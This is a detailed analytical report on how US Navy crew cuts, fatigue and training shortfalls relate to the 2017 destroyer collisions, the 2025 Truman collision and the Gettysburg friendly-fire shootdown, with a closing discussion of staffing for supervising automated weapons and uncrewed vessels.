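Poor training and teamwork fit all four accidents best. Urgent missions do not explain them well, because according to the review, only the Lake Champlain was under pressure from an outside military task at the time. The training discs that replaced the Navy's school for new officers in 2003 cannot account for the mistakes of the Antietam's captain, who had almost certainly joined long before then. Confusing touch-screen controls played a part only on the John S. McCain.

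The effect of crew size is difficult to test this way because the Navy had applied optimal manning to both cruisers and destroyers, leaving no group of ships with uncut crews to compare. The review did not name a shortage of sailors as a cause of either cruiser's accident. On the Lake Champlain, four senior specialists were available, but the problem was that they all went to eat at once. A larger crew might have provided better replacements, but staggering the specialists' meals might also have solved the problem.

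### Contribution is easier to support than cause

A shortage of sailors contributed to a collision if it made the collision more likely. It was a cause in a stronger sense if the collision would not have happened without it.

Crewing plausibly contributed to both collisions. The Fitzgerald lacked a senior navigation specialist, and its bridge team was tired. The John S. McCain's crew was also tired, and optimal manning had influenced the design of its bridge system and the training that came with it. A shortage of rested, experienced people is better supported as a cause than a shortage of people in general. Vacancies and poor training in 2017 are also better supported than the Navy's cuts to positions a decade earlier.

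The evidence does not show that a crew of the size the Navy used in 2001 would have avoided either collision. More sailors would not necessarily have made the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck slow down or call her captain. The John S. McCain already had an expert helmsman aboard, but he was not due on watch until 06:00. There is also no sound way to assign crew size a percentage of the blame, because the Navy cut crews, training and repair support over the same years.

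Better evidence would require comparing ships. The retired captain on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog suggested investigating a ship that had not had a collision just as thoroughly, to see whether it had the same problems. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review recommended adding sailors to one ship in training and comparing the workload there with that on a ship with a similar schedule. Such a trial could show whether a larger crew works shorter hours. If it also recorded sleep, it could test one of the links investigators have so far had to infer.

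## What did the Navy change after 2017, and are its crews now large enough and rested?

The Navy now gives the officers who drive its ships far more training than it did in 2017, and it has raised its estimate of the crew a destroyer needs to roughly the 2001 level. But it has been slow to fill the extra positions. Sailors slept an average of 5.25 hours a day, according to the figure the Navy reported to Congress in 2023, which is no more than they slept before the collisions.

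### The reforms and the failings behind them

In January 2018, the Navy set up a committee led by its second most senior officer and its under secretary to act on the Comprehensive Review and the Strategic Readiness Review. The committee merged 117 recommendations into 111 and then dropped eight, according to Defense Daily. Changes in 2018 included a readiness command in Japan, checks on officers' competence and new rules for qualifying watchstanders, according to the U.S. Navy (2019).

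| Reform | Failing it addressed |
|---|---|
| Cancelling the risk plans that excused expired certifications | Ships in Japan sailed for months with their training out of date |
| Creating a readiness command in Japan | The same commanders prepared the ships and used them |
| Assessing ships before their first voyage after maintenance | Crews left the repair yard out of practice |
| Lengthening officers' training and testing their ship handling | Officers stood watch without knowing the rules or their radars well |
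| Giving each sailor the same watch hours every day | Crews came on watch tired |
| Recalculating crew requirements | The Navy's model left out part of the crew's work |
| Restoring lookouts on both sides, and physical throttles | Nobody on the Fitzgerald was watching to starboard, and nobody on the John S. McCain noticed that the throttles no longer matched |

Shortly before the committee's first annual report, its co-chair, Admiral Bill Moran, said the Navy had implemented 87 of the 111 reforms and expected to implement the rest by the end of the fiscal year, Inside Defense reported. The Navy gave the number as 91 in the annual report. Moran said an implemented reform would count as complete only when the Navy had watched its effects for long enough to judge whether the change was right. The early totals therefore don't show whether the reforms worked.

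### Readiness checks and officer training

Before 2017, captains in Japan seemed unable to refuse a mission. In February 2019, Admiral John Aquilino, the head of the Pacific Fleet, told Congress that he had recently kept ships back from deployment because they were not ready, according to Navy Times (2019). The new assessments after maintenance were meant to encourage commanders to raise such concerns before a ship sailed. Aquilino's statement suggests that headquarters had become more willing to refuse deployments. But he was speaking less than two years after the collisions, when the Navy was under close scrutiny, so his statement does not show that the change lasted.

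The evidence on officer training is stronger. Cary Russell, who directed GAO's work on the subject, told Navy Times (2022) that surface warfare officers now received about three times as much ship-driving training over their careers as in 2017. GAO had found in 2019 that their proficiency still needed work. Captain James Harney, who oversaw training for the surface force, said that test scores had been rising since then. Russell, an outside auditor, was describing the amount of training, so the evidence of improved skill comes from Harney, who worked for the command responsible for that training.

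### New watch schedules without more sleep

In November 2017, the surface force adopted a fatigue policy based on fixed daily watches timed to the body clock. Captains were also supposed to plan for at least seven hours of sleep, shifts of at most eight hours and workdays of at most 12 hours.

GAO tested the policy in 2020 by surveying a random sample of surface warfare officers. It received 351 valid responses, a response rate of 41 percent, and analysed those from the 143 officers who had been at sea in the previous year and had stood watch in charge of navigation, combat systems or engineering. The results below are estimates for all such officers, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

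| On the officer's most recent deployment | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| Had a watch schedule timed to the body clock | Nearly 90% |
| Slept seven hours or more a day | 14% |
| Slept five hours or less a day | 67% |
| Had workdays that were not limited to 12 hours | 88% |
| Had shifts that were not limited to eight hours | 82% |
| Had leaders who ignored individual fatigue in routine operations | 38% |

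GAO's survey left out enlisted sailors, and the officers who replied may have differed from those who did not. But a Navy survey that year, with more than 10,000 responses from officers and enlisted sailors, gave similar results. In that survey, 85 percent had a schedule timed to the body clock, and the average respondent slept 5.4 hours a day. The Navy's sample was not random, but it was much larger than GAO's.

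The Navy had therefore carried out the part of the policy on watch schedules, but sailors were still not getting enough sleep. The most common schedule, three hours on and nine off, takes up only six hours a day, but other work fills much of the remaining time. Respondents to the Navy's survey spent 69 percent of their waking hours on work, or almost 13 hours a day for someone who sleeps 5.4. They named workload, meetings and drills as the main obstacles to sleep. Most officers in GAO's survey said work requirements and crew shortages kept them from managing fatigue effectively.

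These answers support the argument that small crews reduce sailors' sleep, but they are officers' opinions about the cause. Neither survey compared sleep on well-crewed and short-handed ships.

When the Navy reissued the policy in December 2020, it raised the minimum sleep to 7.5 hours and directed captains to follow the guidelines, but dropped the eight-hour limit on shifts. The Navy's training inspectors had begun checking in early 2020 whether ships had practices for managing fatigue, but they visited each ship only about once every three years and did not measure whether its crew was rested.

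According to the reissued policy, a sailor's performance falls rapidly after 18 hours awake, to 75 percent of normal or less. The three officers on the Fitzgerald's bridge had been awake for 19 to 22 hours when the ship collided with the ACX Crystal.

### A higher requirement and a wider gap

After 2017, the Navy reassessed the workload aboard its ships and raised its crew requirements by 32 people per destroyer, 27 per cruiser (about 7 percent) and 23 per ship in one class of amphibious transport (about 6 percent).

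GAO found that in August 2020 the average destroyer had 85 percent of the enlisted sailors it required, a shortage of 48. This implies that it required about 320 and had about 270. The table compares these numbers with GAO's earlier averages.

| Enlisted sailors on the average destroyer | 2001 | 2009 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 324 | 259 | About 320 |
| Sailors assigned | 290 | 240 | About 270 |
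| Share of requirement | 90% | 93% | 85% |

When the Navy's analysts recounted the work, they arrived at nearly the same crew requirement as before optimal manning. The match may be partly a coincidence, because destroyers' equipment and the rules for counting work had both changed, but it is still good evidence that the 2009 requirement was too low. The average destroyer had also regained about 30 of the 50 sailors it had lost, even though its crew now looked further below strength than in 2009.

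Across the surface fleet, GAO's monthly crewing data for 140 ships show that the average enlisted shortfall rose from 8 percent of the requirement in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020, partly because the Navy raised the requirement. On destroyers, the 32 added positions equal two-thirds of the shortage of 48. Sailors on these ships may have had no more work than before, because the Navy had only begun to count work that crews were already doing.

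The shortage also varied between classes. Dock landing ships met or exceeded their enlisted requirement in 33 of the 48 months that GAO examined. Nimitz-class aircraft carriers had the largest shortfall, between about 300 and 565 sailors per ship.

In February 2020, Vice Admiral Brown, then commander of the surface force, told Congress that the Navy's commitment to the two reviews had left the force "manned, trained, and equipped for success" (Brown, 2020, *Unit Readiness in the Pacific Fleet*). His claim about crewing is hard to reconcile with the 15 percent shortfall that GAO measured that September.

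### Measuring the gap against funded positions

Until February 2021, the Navy's internal reports compared the number of sailors aboard each ship with the number of positions the Navy had funded, as its readiness scores had done in the 2000s. This method hid part of the shortage, because the Navy never funded more than 94 percent of the enlisted positions the surface fleet required between fiscal years 2017 and 2020.

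For example, a destroyer with 272 enlisted sailors for 320 required positions and 300 funded ones would have 85 percent of its required positions filled but 91 percent of its funded ones. The Navy has to notify Congress when a ship falls below 90 percent, so whether it has to report a ship can depend on which positions it counts.

Congress first required reports on short-handed ships in 2018, and the Navy measured crews against funded positions. In late 2019, Congress changed the law so that the Navy had to measure them against both the crew requirement and funded positions.

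The Navy began including the requirement in its monthly updates in February 2021, and a memorandum that December made the practice permanent. But it still set its crewing targets as shares of funded positions, and officials told GAO that they had not based the targets on any analysis or assessment of risk. GAO later accepted that the Navy had begun to review the targets each year and adjust them for risk.

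The Navy also cannot fill new positions quickly. Officials said it could take two or three years to get a new position into the budget, and they planned to phase in the additional destroyer positions over several years so recruiting could keep up. In 2019, the Navy projected it would need about 371,000 active-duty personnel by 2033 to crew a larger fleet, compared with about 345,000 in 2020. GAO reported in 2023 that basing the projections on required positions instead of funded ones added another 3,000 to 10,000 people over 30 years.

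The Strategic Readiness Review called for crews with some spare capacity, so sailors could rest, train and take on extra duties. In 2020, most ship classes lacked enough people even for the work the Navy had counted.

### The 2023 fatigue review

In October 2023, GAO examined a report on fatigue that the Navy had sent to Congress that March. Surface sailors slept an average of 5.25 hours a day. They had an average of 6.26 hours a day available for sleep, over an hour less than the 7.5 hours that Navy policy required.

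The average came from a voluntary survey that ships take twice in a three-year cycle, which only 43 percent of sailors completed in fiscal year 2022. It is slightly lower than the 2020 survey's 5.4 hours and the pre-collision figure of a little under six hours. The methods differ, so the numbers do not prove that sleep got worse, but they show no improvement.

The Navy told Congress that most deployed ships had met its goals for managing fatigue, but officials could not give GAO documents to confirm this. They acknowledged that engineering and combat systems departments had made less progress than others because they had worse shortages of qualified sailors. Small ships such as minesweepers also struggled because they had fewer people to share watches. The difference between departments is some of the best evidence that shortages of sailors cause fatigue, because departments on the same ship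 share a captain and missions. However, this evidence comes from officials' descriptions, without figures for how much each department slept.

The Navy also began two pilot programmes in 2020 to measure fatigue more promptly. In one, sailors wore rings or watches that recorded their sleep and activity. The other was a scheduling system that could use the recordings to plan watch duty and other work. By 2023, the Navy had tried the devices on 11 ships and installed the scheduling system on nine. Officials thought both were promising but had no dedicated money to expand them, so most captains still had to ask sailors how tired they were.

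In the Navy's 2022 survey, sailors named workload as the main cause of poor sleep, followed by uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy had agreed to replace mattresses every three years instead of every five, but no office would pay for better ones. To reduce the workload, officials were developing a plan to fill every required position within 15 years. Even if the Navy carries out the plan on time, some ships will remain short of sailors until the late 2030s.

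### Junior sailors in senior positions

In April 2024, GAO reported that the Navy's rules for calculating fit counted some junior enlisted sailors as filling positions meant for senior ones. When GAO recalculated the May 2023 data without one of these rules, fewer sailors counted as fit for positions linked to nuclear-powered ships.

Such rules can hide shortages like the Fitzgerald's lack of a chief quartermaster, because a ship with too many junior sailors could report good fit while its watch teams remained inexperienced.

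GAO made 11 recommendations, including removing these rules. The Navy agreed with six, partly agreed with two and rejected three, including one to set thresholds for reporting shortages of specialist skills to Congress. The Navy estimated that it would stop counting junior sailors as senior ones in its reports to Congress by September 2024, but in May 2026 GAO was still waiting for proof that it had. By then, the Navy had fully carried out only one of the 11 recommendations.

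### Crews and sleep in 2026

The Navy has a better record on the 2021 study's recommendations. By January 2026, it had carried out four of the eight, according to GAO. All four concern how the Navy measures and plans. It issued instructions on collecting fatigue data, began to track crews against requirements, reviewed its crewing targets and improved its personnel projections.

The other four were still open. They would require the Navy to use the fatigue data, address the causes of lost sleep, help ships that do not follow the policy, and account for the time new training will take. The Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue. It expected to decide how to fund and run a monitoring system by September 2027 and to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. GAO still wanted it to address the shortage of personnel.

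Cordle, the retired captain who had argued in 2017 for a shorter workweek, thought progress had been too slow. In *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, he wrote in July 2026 that the Navy still had no overarching programme for fatigue education, research and policy. Before he retired in 2025, he had tried to define such a programme in a single document, but no one in the Navy would take responsibility for the problem. He considered the choice of a lead office an important step. He also wrote that "little has changed" since the collisions. The sleep figures are consistent with that, but officer training has changed more than the phrase implies.

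A study published in July 2026 analyzed survey responses from nearly 16,000 sailors between 2021 and 2024, according to *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (Seck, 2026). The sailors served on destroyers, cruisers, amphibious ships, littoral combat ships and minesweepers. On five-point scales, their average ratings were 3.77 for job stress, 3.34 for the effect of fatigue on their work and 2.66 for burnout. They reported about 14 days of poor mental health a month and nearly nine of poor physical health.

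The sample is large, but it combines four years of answers, so the averages cannot show whether conditions improved during that time. They are also a poor guide to conditions in 2025 or 2026. Sailors also reported napping on about 1.5 days a week. Seck wrote that the study appeared to prove the value of naps. Survey answers are weak evidence for this, because sailors who have time to nap may also have less work.

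### The Harry S. Truman collision

At 23:45 on 12 February 2025, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, Egypt, while approaching the Suez Canal. Nobody was seriously hurt. The Navy released its investigation that December and concluded that the collision was avoidable, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

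The captain of the Harry S. Truman, Dave Snowden, left the bridge at 22:55 and planned to sleep until 03:00. The carrier was then making 19 knots instead of the planned 10, and it was still making 19 at 23:29, when the plan called for 5. Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds* gives this timeline from the investigation. Snowden had told the officer of the deck to notify him if another vessel came within 1,000 yards, one-sixth of the distance the captain of the Fitzgerald had set. At 19 knots, a ship covers 1,000 yards in about a minute and a half, so the order left him very little time to respond.

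As the carrier passed other vessels, the officer of the deck did not consult Snowden or the combat information center. The bridge team then misjudged which way the Besiktas-M was turning. When Snowden reached the bridge, the merchant ship was only 500 yards away. The officer of the deck ordered the rudder hard left, and 15 seconds later Snowden ordered it hard right. The investigation found that Snowden's order probably prevented worse damage and possibly deaths, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

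Rear Admiral Todd Whalen, who endorsed the investigation, wrote that an impact 100 feet farther forward would probably have breached a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep. Eight sailors were on duty less than ten feet from where the ships collided.

The deck watchstanders worked six hours on and six off, and said they slept two to four hours a day, split between watches. Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* reported that this schedule gave them 84 hours of watch a week, one and a half times the 56 in the Navy's crewing model. Some said they had to choose between eating and sleeping. The investigators thought sailors who claimed five to seven hours were overstating their sleep. If sailors on other ships do the same, the averages in the Navy's surveys are too high.

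The investigation named four root causes:

- the officer of the deck's poor seamanship, including the excessive speed
- the navigator's failure to guide the ship safely and advise the captain
- poor teamwork by watch teams with little training and experience in ship handling
- Snowden's decision to leave responsibility for safe navigation to the navigator and the officer of the deck

The investigators treated fatigue and schedule pressure as contributing factors. Department heads described a "just get it done" atmosphere, and senior leaders had come to accept certain risks because of the pace of operations. Several watchstanders had worried about the speed, but none told the officer of the deck, the navigator or the captain. The investigators also faulted the Besiktas-M for poor seamanship and for not keeping its course and speed. That finding is less certain because they could not interview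 its crew or obtain evidence from the ship.

The investigators compared the accident to the Fitzgerald's. In both, the captain was off the bridge at night in heavy traffic, the ship was going faster than originally planned, and the bridge team did not use the combat information center. The Navy had spent seven years trying to correct these failings.

However, the Truman collision is not a fair test of every reform. Surface force commanders issued the 2017 fatigue policy, but carriers belong to separate naval air force commanders. The investigators recommended that the naval air forces adopt their own instruction on crew rest, with watches timed to the body clock. By September 2025, the Navy had extended its crew-rest policy to carriers. The Navy had also reserved the carrier navigator's job for aviators, who do not go through the surface officers' expanded ship-handling training, and the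 investigators suggested opening the job to surface officers. The collision therefore shows that the Navy had not applied the lessons of 2017 to all its large ships. It is weaker evidence of whether the reforms work on destroyers, and a single accident cannot show whether collisions have become more or less likely.

The accident is also weak evidence that the carrier had too few sailors. A schedule of six hours on and six off needs two people for each station, while the 56-hour week in the Navy's model needs three. The ship may have been short of qualified watchstanders, or its leaders may have assigned them to other work. The Navy did cite "low manning levels" in another accident on the same deployment, on 6 May 2025, when a wire that stops landing aircraft failed and a fighter jet went into the sea. The crew had missed a faulty part during maintenance the day before, and investigators also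 blamed poor training and the strain of combat operations.

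## What does the record say about supervising automated weapons with fewer people?

In the 2000s, the Navy's air-defence performance declined while it cut crews, training courses and spare parts. In December 2024, its cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter after mistaking it for a missile. Investigators blamed faulty identification systems, too little training and the captain's judgment. The Navy's public summary of their findings does not mention a shortage of sailors.

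### Aegis during the crew cuts

American cruisers and destroyers defend themselves with Aegis, a system that links the SPY-1 radar to computers and missiles. It automates much of the tracking of large numbers of aircraft, missiles and ships. Sailors in the combat information center still maintain the equipment, check what each contact is and normally decide whether to fire.

In 2010, the Balisle panel found that the radar's "manpower, parts, training and performance are in decline", according to a Navy Times article quoted by CDR Salamander (2010) in *While the CNO collects vanity Diversity awards*. The panel thought the radar had always been the best-supported system in the surface fleet, so it expected less important equipment to be in worse condition.

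Reports of equipment failures had risen by 41 percent since fiscal year 2004, and reports of failures for which crews needed outside technical help had risen by 45 percent. It is unclear from the article whether these figures cover only Aegis, but Navy inspectors also saw the radar's performance on cruisers and destroyers worsen steadily over the same period.

The panel said this happened because technicians had not learned everything they needed to maintain the radar and could not get money for spares such as voltage regulators. On destroyers, the technician was often also the supervisor, and so had no supervisor to ask when stuck. Captains knowingly ran the radar without replacement parts, and the panel warned that crews would come to tolerate poor performance.

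The lone technician is the best evidence here that small crews weakened a weapon system, though a second technician could not have repaired the radar without parts either. Representative Gene Taylor, who chaired one of the subcommittees at the House Armed Services Committee's July 2010 hearing, said small crews were leaving electronics unrepaired and the Navy had also tried to save money on spare parts. The Navy had just taken on the job of using the same radars to defend the country against ballistic missiles.

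### Falling results in air-defence exercises

Rodney and colleagues reported in 2009 that results in a major air-defence exercise had fallen noticeably over several years. They gave no figures because the results came from a classified briefing. They linked the decline mainly to a reorganisation of training in 2004, though it coincided with the crew cuts.

That year, the Navy merged its Aegis training centre into a larger organisation. It cut about 40 enlisted positions from the centre's port branches and dropped five courses, including those for combat information center teams and for the officers who direct a force's air defence. Staff at the Atlantic surface force's headquarters said these changes had removed an important step between training individuals and training whole teams.

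Rear Admiral Hicks, who ran the Aegis missile defence programme, reviewed the problem in April 2009 and named three causes. The Navy kept installing combat systems and data links with known defects, crews had too little training and experience, and personnel decisions made over the previous five to seven years had unintended effects. Commanders had missed chances to intercept targets and had let aircraft into areas they were supposed to protect.

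Hicks listed reduced staffing as one of three causes of worse air defence, but did not measure how much it contributed. Smaller crews may also have made the loss of training courses more harmful, because senior sailors had less time to teach aboard ship.

Some of the technical problems have persisted. In fiscal year 2025, the Navy tested a recent version of Aegis on the Chosin, one of the two ships that inspectors had found unfit for combat in 2008. Testers still had concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the displays and the SPY-1 radar, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

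### How the Gettysburg shot down a friendly fighter

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships accompanying the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024. Three days later, the carrier launched air strikes on Yemen.

Several systems helped the Gettysburg tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers an electronic query from the ship, a method called Identification Friend or Foe. They also share their positions through the Link 16 data network. The ship's radar and a radar plane show where contacts are and how they are moving.

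All of these had problems that night. About an hour after the strikes began, Link 16 failed for roughly three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The identification system and the radar on the plane overhead also malfunctioned. The cruiser had to reduce its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and it restored full coverage only shortly before it fired, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

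The Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators this surprised him, and he raised his concern with his superiors at the time.

The Aviationist reported that the Gettysburg's combat information center was changing shifts as the defending aircraft returned to the carrier. Some sailors believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two-seat F/A-18 fighters still in the air appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team decided they were anti-ship missiles.

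Within about a minute, the cruiser fired a missile at each of two friendly fighters. The crew of the first watched the missile change course toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed about 100 feet from its target. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on a contact that had been labelled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The delay could not affect the first two aircraft, but it left others at risk.

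### Faults, training, fatigue and command decisions

The identification system had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not matching its data with other sensors' tracks. Link 16 had also lost its connection many times. The crew did not properly report these failures up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch at the time did not know the identification system was not working. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

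The Navy found that the identification fault was in the software and also affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist lists faults in the cruiser's identification system and the plane's radar, so its statement that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown is misleading.

The cruiser had also operated with the carrier for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A planned ten-day training voyage for the whole group had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. The Gettysburg did not take part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

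There is much less evidence about fatigue. Investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Business Insider, which also read the investigation, reported that crew fatigue may have played a role. Neither account says how much the sailors had slept or that tiredness caused a particular mistake. Investigators did say that fatigue contributed to the loss of another fighter in May 2025, when tired sailors took shortcuts in maintaining the carrier's landing equipment.

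The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" because he had other information that weighed against it. He had lost track of the situation, and his team did not help him understand it. Watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake, but did not forcefully challenge the decision. The admiral commanding the group should also have stopped the second shot, though he had only about a minute.

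The faulty equipment and the poor decision are compatible explanations. The faults explain why the fighters looked suspicious. The lawyer saw friendly symbols, however, which supports the investigators' view that someone could have corrected the mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited practice.

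The Navy did not cite crew size in its public explanation of the shootdown, though U.S. Fleet Forces Command did cite a shortage of sailors for the fighter lost in May 2025. Asked about the Truman's collision with a merchant ship, a senior Navy official said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled across the whole fleet, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

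More sailors would not have repaired the software or given the two ships more time together. They might have helped if the cruiser lacked technicians to diagnose the faults or experienced people to question the captain, but no published evidence shows that it lacked either. The Navy blacked out much of the report, so the public version could be missing a finding about staffing.

Other crews with different equipment can also misidentify aircraft. In February 2024, a German warship in the region mistakenly fired on an American drone. The ship's missiles missed because its radar system malfunctioned, Business Insider reported.

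### Automation on the Navy's cruisers

The Gettysburg belongs to a class of cruisers on which the Navy had tried to automate some of the crew's work. After the Smart Ship trial on the Yorktown in the 1990s, the Navy installed similar automation on some of the other cruisers. Rodney and colleagues listed the cruisers with and without this automation separately, so their crews can be compared before and after most of the cuts.

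| Enlisted sailors per cruiser | With Smart Ship automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement, fiscal year 2002 | 316 | 336 |
| Sailors aboard, fiscal year 2002 | 351 | 358 |
| Requirement, March 2009 | 297 | 310 |
| Sailors aboard, March 2009 | 295 | 294 |

In 2002, the automated cruisers required 20 fewer sailors than the others, or about 6 percent, compared with a 15 percent reduction on the Yorktown. The groups may have differed in other ways, so automation might not account for all of the 20-sailor difference.

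By 2009, the Navy's older cruisers, which lacked the automation, had crews as small as those of the cruisers that had it. The older ships still required 13 more sailors, but they had one fewer aboard. The Navy had apparently cut crews on ships where it had not installed the equipment that was supposed to make the cuts possible.

Automation has clearly saved work in ordinary navigation, as the small bridge teams of modern cargo ships show. The Aegis system also lets a ship track more contacts than its sailors could by hand, but that added capability does not necessarily reduce the crew the ship needs.

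### Two ships designed for small crews

The Littoral Combat Ship and the Zumwalt-class destroyer are better tests of the original idea of optimal manning, because the Navy intended them to have small crews from the start.

The Navy planned a core crew of 40 for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. About 15 more sailors would operate whichever set of mission equipment the ship carried, and a separate team would look after its aircraft. The Navy added ten people to the core crew for the first ship's deployment to Singapore in 2013, but GAO reported in 2014 that sailors still slept about six hours a day. In 2016, the Navy decided to merge the core crew and the mission team into a single crew of 70, about a quarter more than the 55 it had first planned.

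The crew grew because there was more work aboard than the Navy had assumed. The design relied on contractors and shore staff for much of the maintenance, as optimal manning had on older ships. A crew of 40 also had few people to cover for anyone who was ill, asleep or away on a course.

Expectations for the ship were part of the problem. Admiral Harvey told the House Armed Services Committee in 2010 that the Navy had designed and crewed the ship for specific coastal missions. He warned against expecting it to be a destroyer or to accompany an aircraft carrier across the open ocean for long periods. A crew large enough for one narrow mission may be too small if commanders add others.

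In the 1990s, the Navy initially aimed for a crew of about 95 on what became the Zumwalt, a large stealthy destroyer. When the first ship entered service in 2016, the planned crew was about 175, including 28 people for its aircraft. The two figures may not count the same people, but the early goal was clearly too low.

Even so, the Zumwalt's crew of 175 is little more than half the 315 people aboard the Fitzgerald in 2017, although the Zumwalt is the larger ship. Its automation therefore seems to have reduced the crew substantially, but by less than the Navy had hoped. The Navy built only three ships of the class, too few to show whether they are as safe as ordinary destroyers.

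### Plans for uncrewed vessels

The Navy now wants a "hybrid fleet" of ordinary warships and uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. Congress has provided $5 billion for uncrewed maritime systems, including $3.6 billion for surface vessels, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs* reports that the Navy also plans to merge its large and medium uncrewed surface vessel programmes. Because of delays, the Navy may never make the Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine, a permanent programme.

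In June 2026, GAO published *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, an unclassified summary of an audit it had completed in 2025 after interviewing more than 200 officials. GAO found that the Navy had worked on such systems for several decades but had had little success turning its research into equipment for the fleet. Changes of leadership had interrupted reforms, and uncrewed vessels had to compete with traditional ships for money.

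GAO also criticised the Navy for fixing detailed requirements at the start of developing its largest uncrewed vessels, which made the designs slow to produce and hard to adapt. Leading companies instead build a version, test it with users and revise the requirements based on the results. The Navy agreed with GAO's three recommendations and has since put uncrewed systems under a single acquisition office.

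GAO's public summary does not cover how many people would supervise each vessel or how much attention a vessel would need. But if the Navy followed GAO's advice on development and tested early versions with real operators, it could measure their workload before deciding how many to employ.

The average workload alone would not be enough to set that number. Suppose each vessel needs an operator's attention for five minutes an hour, at random times. An operator with three vessels would be busy a quarter of the time on average, and at least two vessels would need attention at once about 2 percent of the time. With six vessels, the average workload would double, but these overlaps would quadruple to about 8 percent of the time.

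This hypothetical calculation assumes that the vessels' needs are unrelated. An attack or a failed data link could affect all six at once, and an operator who managed them easily on a quiet day might then have to ignore most of them. The Navy's workload studies for crewed ships already account for this by including battle conditions as well as routine operations.

### From crew cuts to weapons

Jeffrey Ding's argument about how armed forces buy software, which drew on the John S. McCain's collision, could apply to weapons as well as steering. But it concerns the design and purchase of software more than the number of people supervising it. The Navy did not mention the crew cuts or the 2017 collisions in its summary of the Gettysburg findings. Applying the history of crew cuts to human control of weapons is therefore an inference.

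One reason to compare crew cuts with automated weapons is that the Navy counted on savings from smaller crews before it knew whether they could do the work. At the 2010 hearing, Representative Randy Forbes said the Navy had taken money from crews and upkeep to pay for new equipment, and had pushed the resulting costs beyond its five-year budget. The same could happen with automated weapons if a budget assumed fewer supervisors before anyone had tested whether fewer were enough. But the evidence that this is happening with uncrewed vessels is weak. According to GAO, the Navy wants these vessels mainly so that it can spread its forces out and take greater risks in combat.

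The Navy has also repeatedly underestimated workload, both in its crewing model and for the Littoral Combat Ship. The workload of supervising a weapon may be even harder to estimate, because most of a watch can be uneventful and the demanding part may last only a few minutes.

The loss of human skill can also go unnoticed. Readiness scores improved in the 2000s while destroyers lost sailors, and the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that its identification system had failed. But the Navy's air-defence exercises revealed a decline years before any disaster. Realistic tests can therefore expose weak supervision in advance, though this helps only if commanders act on the results.

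The accidents also suggest that sailors who don't understand their equipment can trust it too much or too little. The Fitzgerald's crew had turned off automatic tracking on a radar, and the John S. McCain's captain chose a manual steering mode because he distrusted the computer. The Gettysburg's team relied too heavily on its technology, according to the Navy's investigators. Sailors on all three ships did not know well enough what their equipment was doing, and adding people would help only if some of them had the training and time to find out.

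Steering and firing differ in important ways, however. The John S. McCain's console carried out rudder and speed orders and did not identify targets, whereas the information on the Gettysburg's screens shaped a decision to use lethal force. A person still made that decision, but human approval gave little protection because the captain and his team were relying on faulty information. An independent source of information, or a colleague prepared to object, would have been more useful than a second person looking at the same screen.

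A bridge team in doubt can also usually slow down. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck had about ten minutes to do so and would have lost little by it. A ship's captain who delays firing at a real missile may lose the ship. By the time the Gettysburg fired, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy units more than 200 times since October 2023, so the crew had good reason to fear a real missile. A rule of always waiting would prevent some friendly-fire accidents but could cause other deaths, so it is harder to determine how many supervisors and how much checking are right than it is on a bridge.

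Finally, outsiders can learn much more from a collision than from a weapons incident. The NTSB investigated both 2017 collisions and publicly disagreed with the Navy about the main cause of one. The Navy ran its own investigation of the Gettysburg incident, released the 152-page report almost a year later with many conclusions blacked out, and declined to say whom it had disciplined. Researchers cannot tell from the published findings how many people were on watch in the combat information center, how experienced they were or how long they had slept.
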